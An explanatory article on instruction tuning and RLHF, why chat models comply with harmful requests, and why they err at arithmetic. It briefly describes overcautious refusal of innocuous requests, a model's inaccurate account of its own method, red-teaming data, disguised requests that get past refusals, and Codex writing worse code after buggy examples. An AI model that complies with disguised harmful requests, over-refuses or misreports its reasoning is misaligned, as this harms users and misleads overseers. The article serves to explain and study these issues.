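# Why chat models get sums wrong and answer harmful requests

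## What is an instruction-tuned model, and what did its makers expect it to get wrong?

An instruction-tuned model is a text predictor that its developers have trained further to do what a user asks. The original text predictor is called the base model, and conversational instruction-tuned models, of which ChatGPT is the best known, are usually called chat models. Chat models have become very strong at mathematics. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test built from research-level problems. But chat models also have a long record of getting sums wrong and helping with requests that their developers trained them to refuse. How often they do either depends on the model and its date, and for sums also on whether the model may write out its steps or use a calculator.

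The OpenAI researchers who built the first widely used instruction-tuned models published what they thought would go wrong. They were specific about harmful requests but said nothing in particular about sums.

### From predicting text to following instructions

A base model learns only to predict the next piece of a text. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing, much of it from the web, split into tokens. Tokens are the units the model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of a word, and in a number it is one or more digits. Given a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model completes 348 + 257 the same way it completes a sentence, one token at a time, without a calculator unless the developer connects one.

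The most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. As Kahn (2022) reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, a user who asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old may well get back similar requests, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model guesses at a pattern as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage". On a webpage, the moon landing request could easily come from a list of writing exercises, and the next line would be another exercise.

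OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they made it from GPT-3 in three steps, with about 40 contractors supplying the human judgements. The moon-landing request serves well to follow the recipe, since *A kinder gentler language model*, a DeepLearning.AI article, names it among the training prompts. (The developers split their prompts between the steps, so a given one need not have gone through all three.)

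First, contractors write demonstrations. For the request here, one of them writes a few sentences that a six-year-old could follow. OpenAI collected about 13,000 prompts with answers like this and trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. The training task is still next-token prediction, but the text is now a small, hand-made set of requests followed by answers.

Next comes the reward model. The partly trained model writes several explanations of the moon landing, and a contractor ranks between four and nine of them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts, a separate model with 6 billion parameters learns to give any answer a score, $r$, so that differences in score match the contractors' choices:

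$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When two explanations have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a contractor is equally likely to pick either. If one scores a point higher, the model predicts that a contractor would pick it 73% of the time. If it scores two points higher, the figure is 88%. The score predicts contractors' choices and doesn't measure truth directly, so an explanation with a wrong date will score well if contractors tend not to notice wrong dates.

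In the last step nobody writes or ranks anything. The model answers some 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers likelier. Left alone, this would push the model towards whatever oddities the reward model happens to overrate. So Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that had learned from demonstrations. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the quantity to maximise is

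$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

where each $\pi$ is the probability that the new or old model gives to the answer, and $\beta$ was 0.02. At that setting, making an answer a thousand times likelier costs about 0.14 points of reward, so the leash is fairly long. The researchers also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because without it the model lost ground on several standard language tests.

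Training a model on human preferences in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the version Axios printed, the resulting model explained the moon landing in a sentence that begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

### Teaching a model to refuse

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't require a separate method. Suppose a user asks for help with a robbery, and the model produces two responses, a plan and a polite refusal. If contractors rank the refusal higher, the reward model learns to score refusals of such requests higher, and reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to refuse them.

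Ouyang and colleagues did not train InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests. The contractors who labelled its training data put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers postponed refusals partly because text that is harmful in one application can be useful in another, and they worried that a model might also refuse innocuous requests.

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI developer, addressed refusals in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected two sets of comparisons. For the first, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary written tasks and picked the better of two responses at each turn. For the second, crowdworkers did red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. They tried to draw out harmful responses and picked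 the more harmful of the two, which training then treated as the worse response. The researchers trained a single preference model (another name for a reward model) on both sets and used its scores as the reward.

The two sets conflict. When Bai and colleagues trained a preference model mainly on one, it did much worse on the other than the roughly 50% it would have scored by guessing. Presumably a preference model that sees only helpfulness data comes to favour the fuller answer, and in red-teaming the fuller answer is usually the harmful one. Training on a mixture solved most of this problem, more easily in larger models, and the resulting assistants were far harder to provoke than those trained only for helpfulness. Still, this method makes refusal a learned preference that competes with helpfulness, and no written rule in the model specifies which requests to refuse.

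Bai and colleagues pointed out that their red-teaming data also had a flaw. Workers kept choosing the more harmful response, so the conversations got worse as they went on. This explored bad behaviour thoroughly, but it was probably a poor way to teach a model how to respond well.

### What OpenAI expected to go wrong

The recipe worked very well for getting a model to follow instructions. Contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had about the same preferences.

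These preferences, though, cover a particular mix of tasks. Generating new text made up 45.6% of the customer prompts and brainstorming another 11.2%. None of the ten categories was calculation, so a model could do well in these comparisons and still be bad at addition.

Ouyang and colleagues reported several "simple mistakes" by InstructGPT, but errors in sums were not among them. The model went along with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It hedged on questions with a fairly plain answer, such as what a cannonball does to a pumpkin. It also did worse as instructions included more constraints, such as a request for ten films from the 1930s set in France. The researchers suspected that the model accepted false premises because too few training prompts contained them, and that it hedged partly because they had told contractors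 to reward humility. Both explanations concern the training data.

Toxic output got a proper measurement. The researchers took 5,000 sentence openings from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts, choosing them to run from mild to very toxic, and had an automatic classifier score each model's completions between 0 and 1. The averages for the 175-billion-parameter models were:

| Instruction before the opening | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
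|---|---|---|
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, the two models are level. Training made the model more responsive to instructions in both directions, with the larger change under the offensive instruction. That difference also depends on model size. It nearly vanishes at 1.3 billion parameters (0.263 against 0.250 for GPT-3) but is even wider at 6 billion (0.512 against 0.261).

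The paper includes a sample similar to the moon-landing example, which the researchers selected to make the point. When given a question about how to get away with a petty crime, GPT-3 wrote more questions, while InstructGPT gave advice. GPT-3's failure to follow instructions had been an accidental safeguard, which instruction tuning removed. Ouyang and colleagues called this readiness to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models, and OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described reliable refusal as an open research problem.

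ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI trained it in much the same way, but added conversations to the training data and this time trained the model to refuse. In its launch notice, OpenAI (2022) listed five limitations. One was that the model would still "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". OpenAI ran a separate filter alongside the model, but expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and block some safe content. The model was also wordy, and it guessed what ambiguous questions meant when it should have asked. It could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was reworded.

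The first problem on the list was answers that sound plausible but are wrong. OpenAI gave three reasons why these were hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. And demonstrations could mislead the model, because they reflect what their human author knows, while the ideal answer depends on what the model knows. Arithmetic illustrates the problem with demonstrations. Suppose a contractor multiplies two five-digit numbers on a calculator and writes down only the product. A model that imitates this learns to state a product at once, whether or not it can compute one. The missing source of truth is much less of an obstacle for sums, since any computer can check them.

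The notice is four years old, and OpenAI has since added a line above it saying that ChatGPT has evolved substantially. One large change that bears on both failures is the reasoning model, which writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its final answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reinforcement learning teaches the company's models to reason at length, try different strategies and recognise mistakes, and the same reasoning helps them apply OpenAI's safety policies to a request. For a sum, the written steps can hold the carries and partial results that a model would otherwise have to work out before writing its first digit.

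### Lacking an ability, or having it and not using it

A model may give a wrong answer because it cannot produce the right one, or because its training has not brought out an ability it has. OpenAI had a working definition of this difference before it published InstructGPT, in an appendix to its paper on Codex, a model that writes computer code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) count a model as capable of a task if it has even a latent capacity to do it. Getting the model to do the task by changing the prompt, fine-tuning the model (training it further on a comparatively small set of examples) or altering its internals would show this capacity. So would success at another task that requires the first. A model is misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and it is capable both of A and of telling the situations where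 the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

The researchers tested this on 158 short programming problems. Before each problem they placed three solved examples, either all correct or all containing a subtle bug such as an off-by-one error. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Since the same model wrote better code after good examples, Chen and colleagues concluded that it was able to write better code and was misaligned. One would expect a text predictor to behave this way, because buggy code tends to come with more buggy code.

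The argument relies on an assumption that Chen and colleagues did not test, that fine-tuning could easily teach Codex to detect an instruction to write correct code. They also conceded that the buggy examples might make the model incapable of writing good code in that setting. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because Codex's training code contains many such bugs.

When a model gets a sum wrong, giving it the same sum under other conditions can help show whether it has the ability to add. If it gets the sum right when it writes out the steps, or after a little fine-tuning, then it had the ability in Chen and colleagues' sense. A probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations, might find the correct digit even when the model writes a wrong one. This is weaker evidence of the ability, because the information may be in a form that the rest of the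 model does not use. A right answer from a calculator is not evidence that the model itself can add. It is harder to show that an ability is missing, because a failure to draw it out may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. The best available sign is errors that persist across many prompts and after fine-tuning, and that grow in a regular way with the length of the numbers.

DROP, one of the tests OpenAI ran on InstructGPT, is a reading test that comes close to arithmetic, because its questions call for comparing, counting or adding figures in a passage. The InstructGPT with 175 billion parameters scored 15.2, against 27.5 for GPT-3. When Ouyang and colleagues put four other passages with answered questions into the prompt, InstructGPT scored 33.3 and GPT-3 scored 35.3, so prompting recovered most of the loss. Some of the loss may also have been a matter of style, since DROP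 measures overlap with a short expected answer and a chatty reply loses points. This fits OpenAI's view that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The training used less than 2% of the computation and data that went into the base model, so it could not teach many new abilities.

Harmful compliance fits the definition of misalignment less well, because the definition depends on what the user would prefer, and a user who asks for harmful help prefers to get it. When InstructGPT gave such help, it was doing what its training rewarded. Calling this misalignment requires replacing the user's preference with the developer's policy. The same tests then apply. A model that refuses a plainly worded request but grants the same request in disguise is able to refuse. If it also labels the disguised version as harmful when asked to classify the text, it is able to recognise the harm. If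 it misclassifies the text too, it may lack that ability. As with Codex, there is also a worry that a strange enough disguise might confuse the model altogether.

Refusals can also make a model's ability harder to measure. In a test of whether a model could help with dangerous biology, a trained refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's method for dealing with this. The company uses probes to detect the refusals and counts each one as a success, which gives an upper bound on what the model could do. According to the post, the few large gains on those tests are likely artifacts of that adjustment.

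## How often do chat models still get sums wrong?

How often chat models get sums wrong depends mostly on how long the numbers are and whether the model can write out its steps before answering. In tests of models from 2024 and 2025, the best ones added numbers of up to 20 digits correctly more than 99% of the time when they could write out their steps. When the prompt asked for only the answer and the numbers had up to 100 digits, leading models taken together got at least a quarter of the sums wrong. In late 2025, about 15% of free chatbots' answers to everyday questions about loans, health or physics contained a calculation error.

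### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

The most thorough test of plain addition is *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), by six researchers at Google. They drew 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits, which makes 10,000 sums per model. Both numbers in a pair were the same length. The researchers gave each model the sum and told it to write just the answer. Several other prompts they tried did not give significantly better accuracy. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model. They then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro again with the ability to run code.

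The grading was lenient, so few of the errors can be due to how the answers were presented. A program deleted any commas from the reply and accepted it if any string of digits exactly matched the right answer. If the right answer was 1234, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" passed.

Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model without code execution as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. By the paper's counts, 17,971 wrong answers across all the models fell into the two main error types described below. That is about 26% of the 70,000 sums in all seven set-ups, so the overall error rate was at least that high, since other types of error are left out. But half of the lengths tested are above 50 digits, so this average is a poor guide to error rates on the sums people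 usually ask for.

GPT-5 did significantly better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so its accuracy did not fall steadily as numbers got longer. For example, it tended to do better on 60-digit numbers than on 59-digit ones.

Bie and colleagues describe their subjects as "frontier reasoning models" but do not state how much reasoning they allowed. This is a serious gap, because a reasoning model told to write just the answer can still work through the columns in its chain of thought before replying. How much GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in this way could change the error rates a great deal, so the models might do better under other settings.

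### Shifted numbers and missed carries

Most of the wrong answers went wrong in one of two ways, and the sum 348 + 257 = 605 can illustrate both.

In a misalignment error, the model adds digits from the wrong columns, as if one number were written too far to the left. For example, shifting 348 one place in 348 + 257 gives 3480 + 257 = 3737. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a misalignment when at least its first six digits matched a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this check about 0.002% of the time, so hardly any of the matches can be accidents.

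A close-carry error happens when a column sums to 9 or 10, just below or just at the point where it carries, and the model gets the carry wrong. In 348 + 257, the units make 15, so the tens column is 4 + 5 plus the carried 1, which makes 10. A model that misses the carry into the hundreds writes 505 instead of 605. In 348 + 247, the tens column makes only 9, so a model that carries anyway writes 695 instead of 595. Because models write numbers from left to right, the researchers looked only at the leftmost wrong digit and checked whether it was off by one in the direction a close-carry error would explain.

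Close-carry and misalignment errors together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The lowest share was 55.6%, for Gemma. Claude mostly made close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. When they misaligned numbers, Gemini typically shifted them by one place and Claude by three, probably because the models split numbers into tokens differently. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

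A close-carry error is harder for a user to spot than a shifted sum, because it tends to leave most of the digits correct and the answer looks right. A shifted sum is usually wrong throughout, so a rough estimate would expose it.

Close carries also help explain why long sums fail so often. Many of the models behaved roughly as if they tossed a biased coin at each close carry, independently of the others. If the chance of a slip is $p$ and the sum has $n$ close carries, the chance of getting through all of them is

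$$(1-p)^n$$

About one column in five is a close carry, so a ten-digit sum has about two and a 75-digit sum about 15. A model that gets each close carry wrong 5% of the time would get the ten-digit sum right 90% of the time, but the 75-digit sum only 46% of the time. Bie and colleagues checked this pattern on sums with exactly 15 close carries. It fitted Gemma best, while several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

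### Do models follow the rules of addition?

A person who knows how to add can still miss a carry. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked whether models apply the rules of addition at all. They built 100,000 additions with numbers of up to 20 digits and prompted the model to think step by step.

Under these conditions the best models rarely failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% of the sums right. Small models did much worse. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 99% on three-digit numbers, 91% on five-digit ones, about 79% from nine digits to thirteen, and 58% at twenty. Oddly, it did better when the researchers put the sums into short word problems, scoring 98% at five digits and 68% at twenty. Reasoning models did not always do better than other models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got only 74% of the sums right,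 against 93% for GPT-4o. Yan and colleagues suggest that such models may overthink easy problems.

One rule they tested is that the order of the numbers makes no difference. They compared A + B with B + A for 50,000 pairs, using only open Llama and Qwen models. With randomness turned off, Llama 3.1 8B got 13,324 pairs (27%) right in one order and wrong in the other. If the model's errors fell at random, the figure would be similar. It got only 43% of the sums right, so the chance of a right answer to A + B and a wrong one to B + A would be 0.43 × 0.57, or about 25%.

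Mismatches that persist over repeated attempts are better evidence that order affects a model's answers. Llama 3.3 70B, which got 80% of sums right, showed a mismatch in all ten attempts on 1,771 pairs, or 3.5%. Qwen2.5-72B did so on only 25 pairs, so at least one large model almost always followed the rule that order doesn't change a sum.

Replacing the digits with letters had a far larger effect. For example, 1996 + 126 became dcce + dae, and the prompt supplied the column method, two worked examples and a complete addition table for the letters. A system that had learned the method independently of the digits should still have got these sums right.

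| Model | Right with digits | Right with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models match familiar patterns and have not learned the rule. Two further results support this. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums, its score with digits rose from 83% to 97%, while its score with letters fell from 0.6% to zero. When they explained the rules of carrying in the prompt, the share of the same model's carrying that another language model judged correct fell from 74% to an average of 45%.

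The conclusion is probably too strong for the best models. Even people who know how to add would make more mistakes if they had to add twenty-letter words using a table. Gemini's score of 56% also suggests that a model that works for longer can apply an unfamiliar table correctly quite often. Still, the result shows that 99% accuracy with digits doesn't guarantee that a model's method will carry over to new symbols.

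### The trouble with 5.9 and 5.11

Some mistakes that users noticed in 2025 involved much shorter numbers. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that one version of GPT-5 could not solve 5.9 = x + 5.11 (the answer is 0.79). Another user in the thread, *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, ran the question 50 times on each of four versions. The version called gpt-5-chat-latest, which does not reason before it answers, was right 4 times. GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting was right 47 times, and two smaller versions on the same setting were right every time.

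These are one person's counts on one question, but the gap is too wide to be luck. Small changes in the question also mattered. The user found that gpt-5-chat-latest was right about 45% of the time when the prompt was on a single line, and another contributor reported that it got 5.90 − 5.11 right. By the definition OpenAI had used for Codex, this looks like an ability the model had but often failed to use.

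United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes a similar failure inside Microsoft 365. When asked to solve 10.9 = x + 10.11, GPT-5 answered −0.21 in one mode. In another mode, it ran code and gave the correct answer, 0.79. The wrong answer is 1 too low, as if the model had treated 10.11 as larger than 10.9 because 11 is more than 9.

The writer then tried the problem in a conversation that allowed switching between models. GPT-5 got it right, then GPT-4o answered −0.21. When GPT-5 tried again with GPT-4o's mistake in the conversation, it also answered −0.21. This was a single run, so the result could be chance, but it resembles the way Codex wrote worse code after seeing buggy examples.

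Chat models can get number problems wrong even when they add correctly. Computational Complexity's *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026) describes a puzzle in which letters stand for digits and ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320. The blogger found seven solutions by hand, which is all of them if A is not zero, but ChatGPT missed some. A model that adds perfectly could still fail this puzzle because solving it requires searching through every case.

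### Everyday calculations

Omni Calculator, which publishes online calculators, built a test called ORCA from 500 practical questions. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) reports how five free chatbots answered them in October 2025 through their ordinary chat interfaces. One question asks what $50,000 will grow to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The answer is $53,892.27. Gemini and Grok gave exactly that figure, while ChatGPT was $16.38 too high and DeepSeek was $1.82 too low.

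| Model | All questions | Mathematics and conversions | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 83.0% | 43.0% |
| Grok 4 | 62.8% | 76.9% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% | 74.1% | 31.3% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 49.4% | 66.7% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 59.9% | 26.6% |

These scores are low partly because the marking was strict. An answer had to match every digit that Omni's calculator displays, so a body mass index of 31.8 counted as wrong when the calculator showed 31.9. The researchers also left out the most trivial questions. Omni has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots cannot replace calculators.

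The breakdown of errors is more useful than the totals because it separates bad arithmetic from bad formulas. Herambourg and colleagues classed 33.4% of the wrong answers as calculation errors and 34.7% as rounding or precision errors. Another 30% came from a wrong formula, wrong assumption or misread input. The five chatbots together got about 45.5% of the answers wrong, so about 15% of all answers had calculation errors, about 16% had rounding or precision errors, and about 14% had a wrong formula, wrong assumption or misread input.

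Omni Calculator's *The ORCA Benchmark Evaluates How Well AIs Deal with Everyday Math* gives examples of two kinds of mistake. Gemini made a subtraction error when converting a fraction to a mixed number, giving a remainder of 12,334,890 instead of 12,344,890. DeepSeek assumed that a six-week-old puppy weighing 3 kg had reached a quarter of its adult weight, whereas Omni's calculator divides the weight by the age in weeks and multiplies by 52. Omni's method is also only a rule of thumb, so DeepSeek's mistake is partly a matter of which rule to use.

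Omni Calculator's *Gemini Scores Ahead in New ORCA Benchmark, Outpacing ChatGPT Accuracy* reports a later run of the test with newer free models. Gemini 3 Flash answered nearly three-quarters of the questions correctly, including 93% of those on mathematics and conversions. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek improved by a few points, and Grok 4.1 did slightly worse. Calculation errors rose from 33% to 40% of all mistakes, but rounding errors had become rarer, which raises the share of every other kind of error. Gemini's calculation errors fell by 15%, while ChatGPT's rose by 12%.

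When ChatGPT was wrong on both attempts at a question, its two answers differed in 65% of cases. For Gemini, the figure was 46%. This fits random slips better than consistent use of a wrong formula, which would tend to give the same wrong number twice.

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) gives a bleaker figure. It tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax and debt, and found mistakes in 57% of answers. Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, according to Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026), so the 57% is not a failure rate for arithmetic. The most common failure, at 37.1%, was an answer that was incomplete in some general way. Another 18.4% of failures left out a required figure, limit or deadline, 6.1% involved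 invented rules and 2.3% involved outdated guidance.

Calculation errors can't be the main problem, though they may account for some of the remaining 36%. The models averaged only 54% even on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning did best overall, at 61%, but it failed two-thirds of the hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures.

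Saturn's test covers much newer models than the other tests do, but gives no error rate for sums. No published test of plain addition or everyday calculation appears to cover models released in the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Their strength in research mathematics doesn't show that they get sums right. In 2025, Google and OpenAI systems won medals at international mathematics competitions while the same companies' chat models still added long numbers incorrectly.

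## What goes wrong inside a model when it calculates?

When a model answers a sum without writing out its working, it must produce the first digit before it has worked out the carries, and most of the errors researchers have traced start there. The model in effect estimates the incoming carry, usually well, but the estimate becomes unreliable when the columns to the right add up to almost exactly 10. Splitting long numbers into tokens causes a different kind of error, and multiplication is hard for reasons that don't apply to addition.

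Most of the evidence about what happens inside models comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, answering without a chain of thought. Outside researchers can read the activations of these models, but not those of GPT-5 or Claude. It is reasonable to guess that the largest models use the same mechanisms.

### Cutting numbers into tokens

GPT-5's better results on numbers whose length is a multiple of three probably come from its tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. Bie and colleagues explain that it takes digits three at a time from the left and puts any remaining one or two into a shorter final token. A number whose length is a multiple of three therefore has no short token. For example, 348257 becomes 348 and 257, while 34825 becomes 348 and 25. The token 348 stands for 348,000 in the first number and 34,800 in the second, and the model has to work out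 which from the digits that follow.

If tokens are the cause, other models with three-digit tokens should show the same cycle. Bie and colleagues measured how often each model misaligned numbers at each length and looked for repeating patterns. GPT-4o, which uses the same kind of tokens, had a clear cycle of three, and so did Claude Opus 4.1. Claude's tokeniser appears to work the same way, since the token count from Anthropic's software goes up by one for every three digits. The Gemini and Gemma models, which seem to read one digit at a time, did not have the cycle.

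A more direct test is to change how the digits are grouped without changing the sum. Bie and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and Strouse (2024) improved GPT-4's accuracy by adding separators to numbers so that the model grouped the digits from the right, as commas do in ordinary writing.

Still, mixed token lengths can't be the main cause of misalignment, because the models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall than the models with three-digit tokens. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help, and that mixing lengths hides part of the benefit. That seems plausible, because a 60-digit number split into three-digit tokens has only 20 tokens to align.

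### Writing the first digit first

People add from the right, so they know each carry by the time they need it, but a model writes its answer from the left. In 147 + 255, the first digit is 4 rather than 3 because 7 + 5 carries into the tens, which then add up to 10 and carry into the hundreds. A model that writes one digit at a time has to work out both carries before it writes the first digit.

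*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one column ahead when they add. To choose the hundreds digit, a model adds the hundreds and checks the tens. If the tens digits add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is one. If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the units, which the model ignores, so it has to guess. By this rule, a model should get the hundreds digit of 147 + 293 right, because the tens add up to 13, but it has to guess for 147 + 255, where they add up to 9.

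They tested the idea on Mistral-7B, Llama 3 and two sizes of Gemma 2. When Mistral or Gemma was about to write the hundreds digit, a probe of its activations could read the tens digit of the answer much better than the units digit, which the probe got right less than 24% of the time. The researchers also built sets of sums with different kinds of carry. The models did well when the tens digits alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds, and badly when the tens digits added up to 9, so that the carry depended on the units. A model that carried wrongly in 256 + 142 = 398 tended to write 400, and one that missed the carry in 246 + 155 = 401 tended to write 391.

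Carries are ambiguous more often when more numbers are added at once. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3 depending on the units (here it is 3, and the answer is 901). With four numbers, 9 of the 37 possible totals for a column are ambiguous in this way, compared with 1 of 19 with two numbers. From these counts, Baeumel and colleagues predicted that a model would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two numbers and 87.8% with four. As they added more numbers, measured accuracy fell roughly as predicted until about eight, when the models did worse than the rule implies.

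These predictions wrongly treat every column total as equally likely. Two random digits add up to 9 about one time in ten, not one in 19, so the rule predicts about 95% accuracy for two numbers. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B scored 92.2%, Mistral 94.0% and Gemma-2-9B 98.8%. Gemma-2-9B beat both the published prediction and the corrected one, so it must get some information from beyond the next column.

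Llama 3 writes three digits in one token, so it produces a three-digit answer all at once. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit numbers to add, which need two tokens. The model got the last digit of the first token right much less often when the carry into that digit started two columns to its right, as in 111,382 + 111,634. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had the same weakness.

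The researchers also intervened inside Gemma-2-9B, where earlier work had found a group of neurons that deal with the tens digit. While the model was calculating 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of those neurons with their activity during 347 + 482, where the tens carry. Across 200 such sums, the probability of the original hundreds digit (5 in this example) fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next digit up (6) rose by 48.8. So these neurons pass on information about the carry, but only about half of the probability moved, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute.

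### Several rough methods at once

The lookahead rule describes which columns affect a digit, but not how the model adds. Its method may not resemble the one taught in schools. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Bie and colleagues, found that a sum activates several independent, flawed mechanisms that together push the model towards the right answer. For 348 + 257, say, one mechanism might favour numbers that end in 5 and another might favour numbers between 590 and 620. The correct answer, 605, fits both. Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly with Llama models and with answers that fit into a single token, so their finding may not extend to long sums.

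Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a similar division of labour in the company's own chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path through the model estimated the answer at roughly 92. Another determined from the 6 and the 9 that the answer had to end in 5, and combining the two results gives 95.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) cites older evidence of the same split. Researchers reported in 2024 that some parts of GPT-2-XL and similar models approximate the size of an answer while other parts work out remainders, such as the last digit.

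A method like this would produce errors that look like missed carries. If the rough path in Claude had given 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85. The last digit would be right and the tens digit one too low, even though no step involved a carry.

When asked how it had got 95, Claude incorrectly said it had used the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, and learned to do sums separately. A model's description of its method after the fact is therefore poor evidence of what it did. Steps that a model writes before its answer are different, because the model reads them as it continues and the answer can depend on them.

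### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, argue that models represent the carry as a quantity that varies smoothly, and only then turn it into a whole number. They call this quantity the carry potential. For a given column it is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the total of the digits one column to the right, $r_2$ the total two columns to the right, and so on. Rounding $\Phi$ down gives the true carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens make 14 and the units make 11, so the carry potential at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is 1, the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 651.

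On this account, the model's estimate of $\Phi$ contains some random noise, and an error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point, and $Q(z)$ is the chance that a normal variable lands more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. Errors should be common when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number and very rare when it is halfway between two whole numbers.

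A potential of 1.51 is about as safe as possible. In 2457 + 3542, by contrast, each of the last three columns makes 9, so the potential at the thousands is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.999. The correct answer is 5999, but an upward error of 0.001 is enough to add a carry, which makes the answer start with 6. In 2412 + 3311, the columns make 7, 2 and 3, so the potential is 0.723, well below 1. With $\sigma$ = 0.05, the formula puts the chance of a wrong carry at 49% for the first sum and about one in 66 million for the second. These numbers illustrate the formula and aren't forecasts, because Wen and colleagues fitted that value of $\sigma$ to much longer sums.

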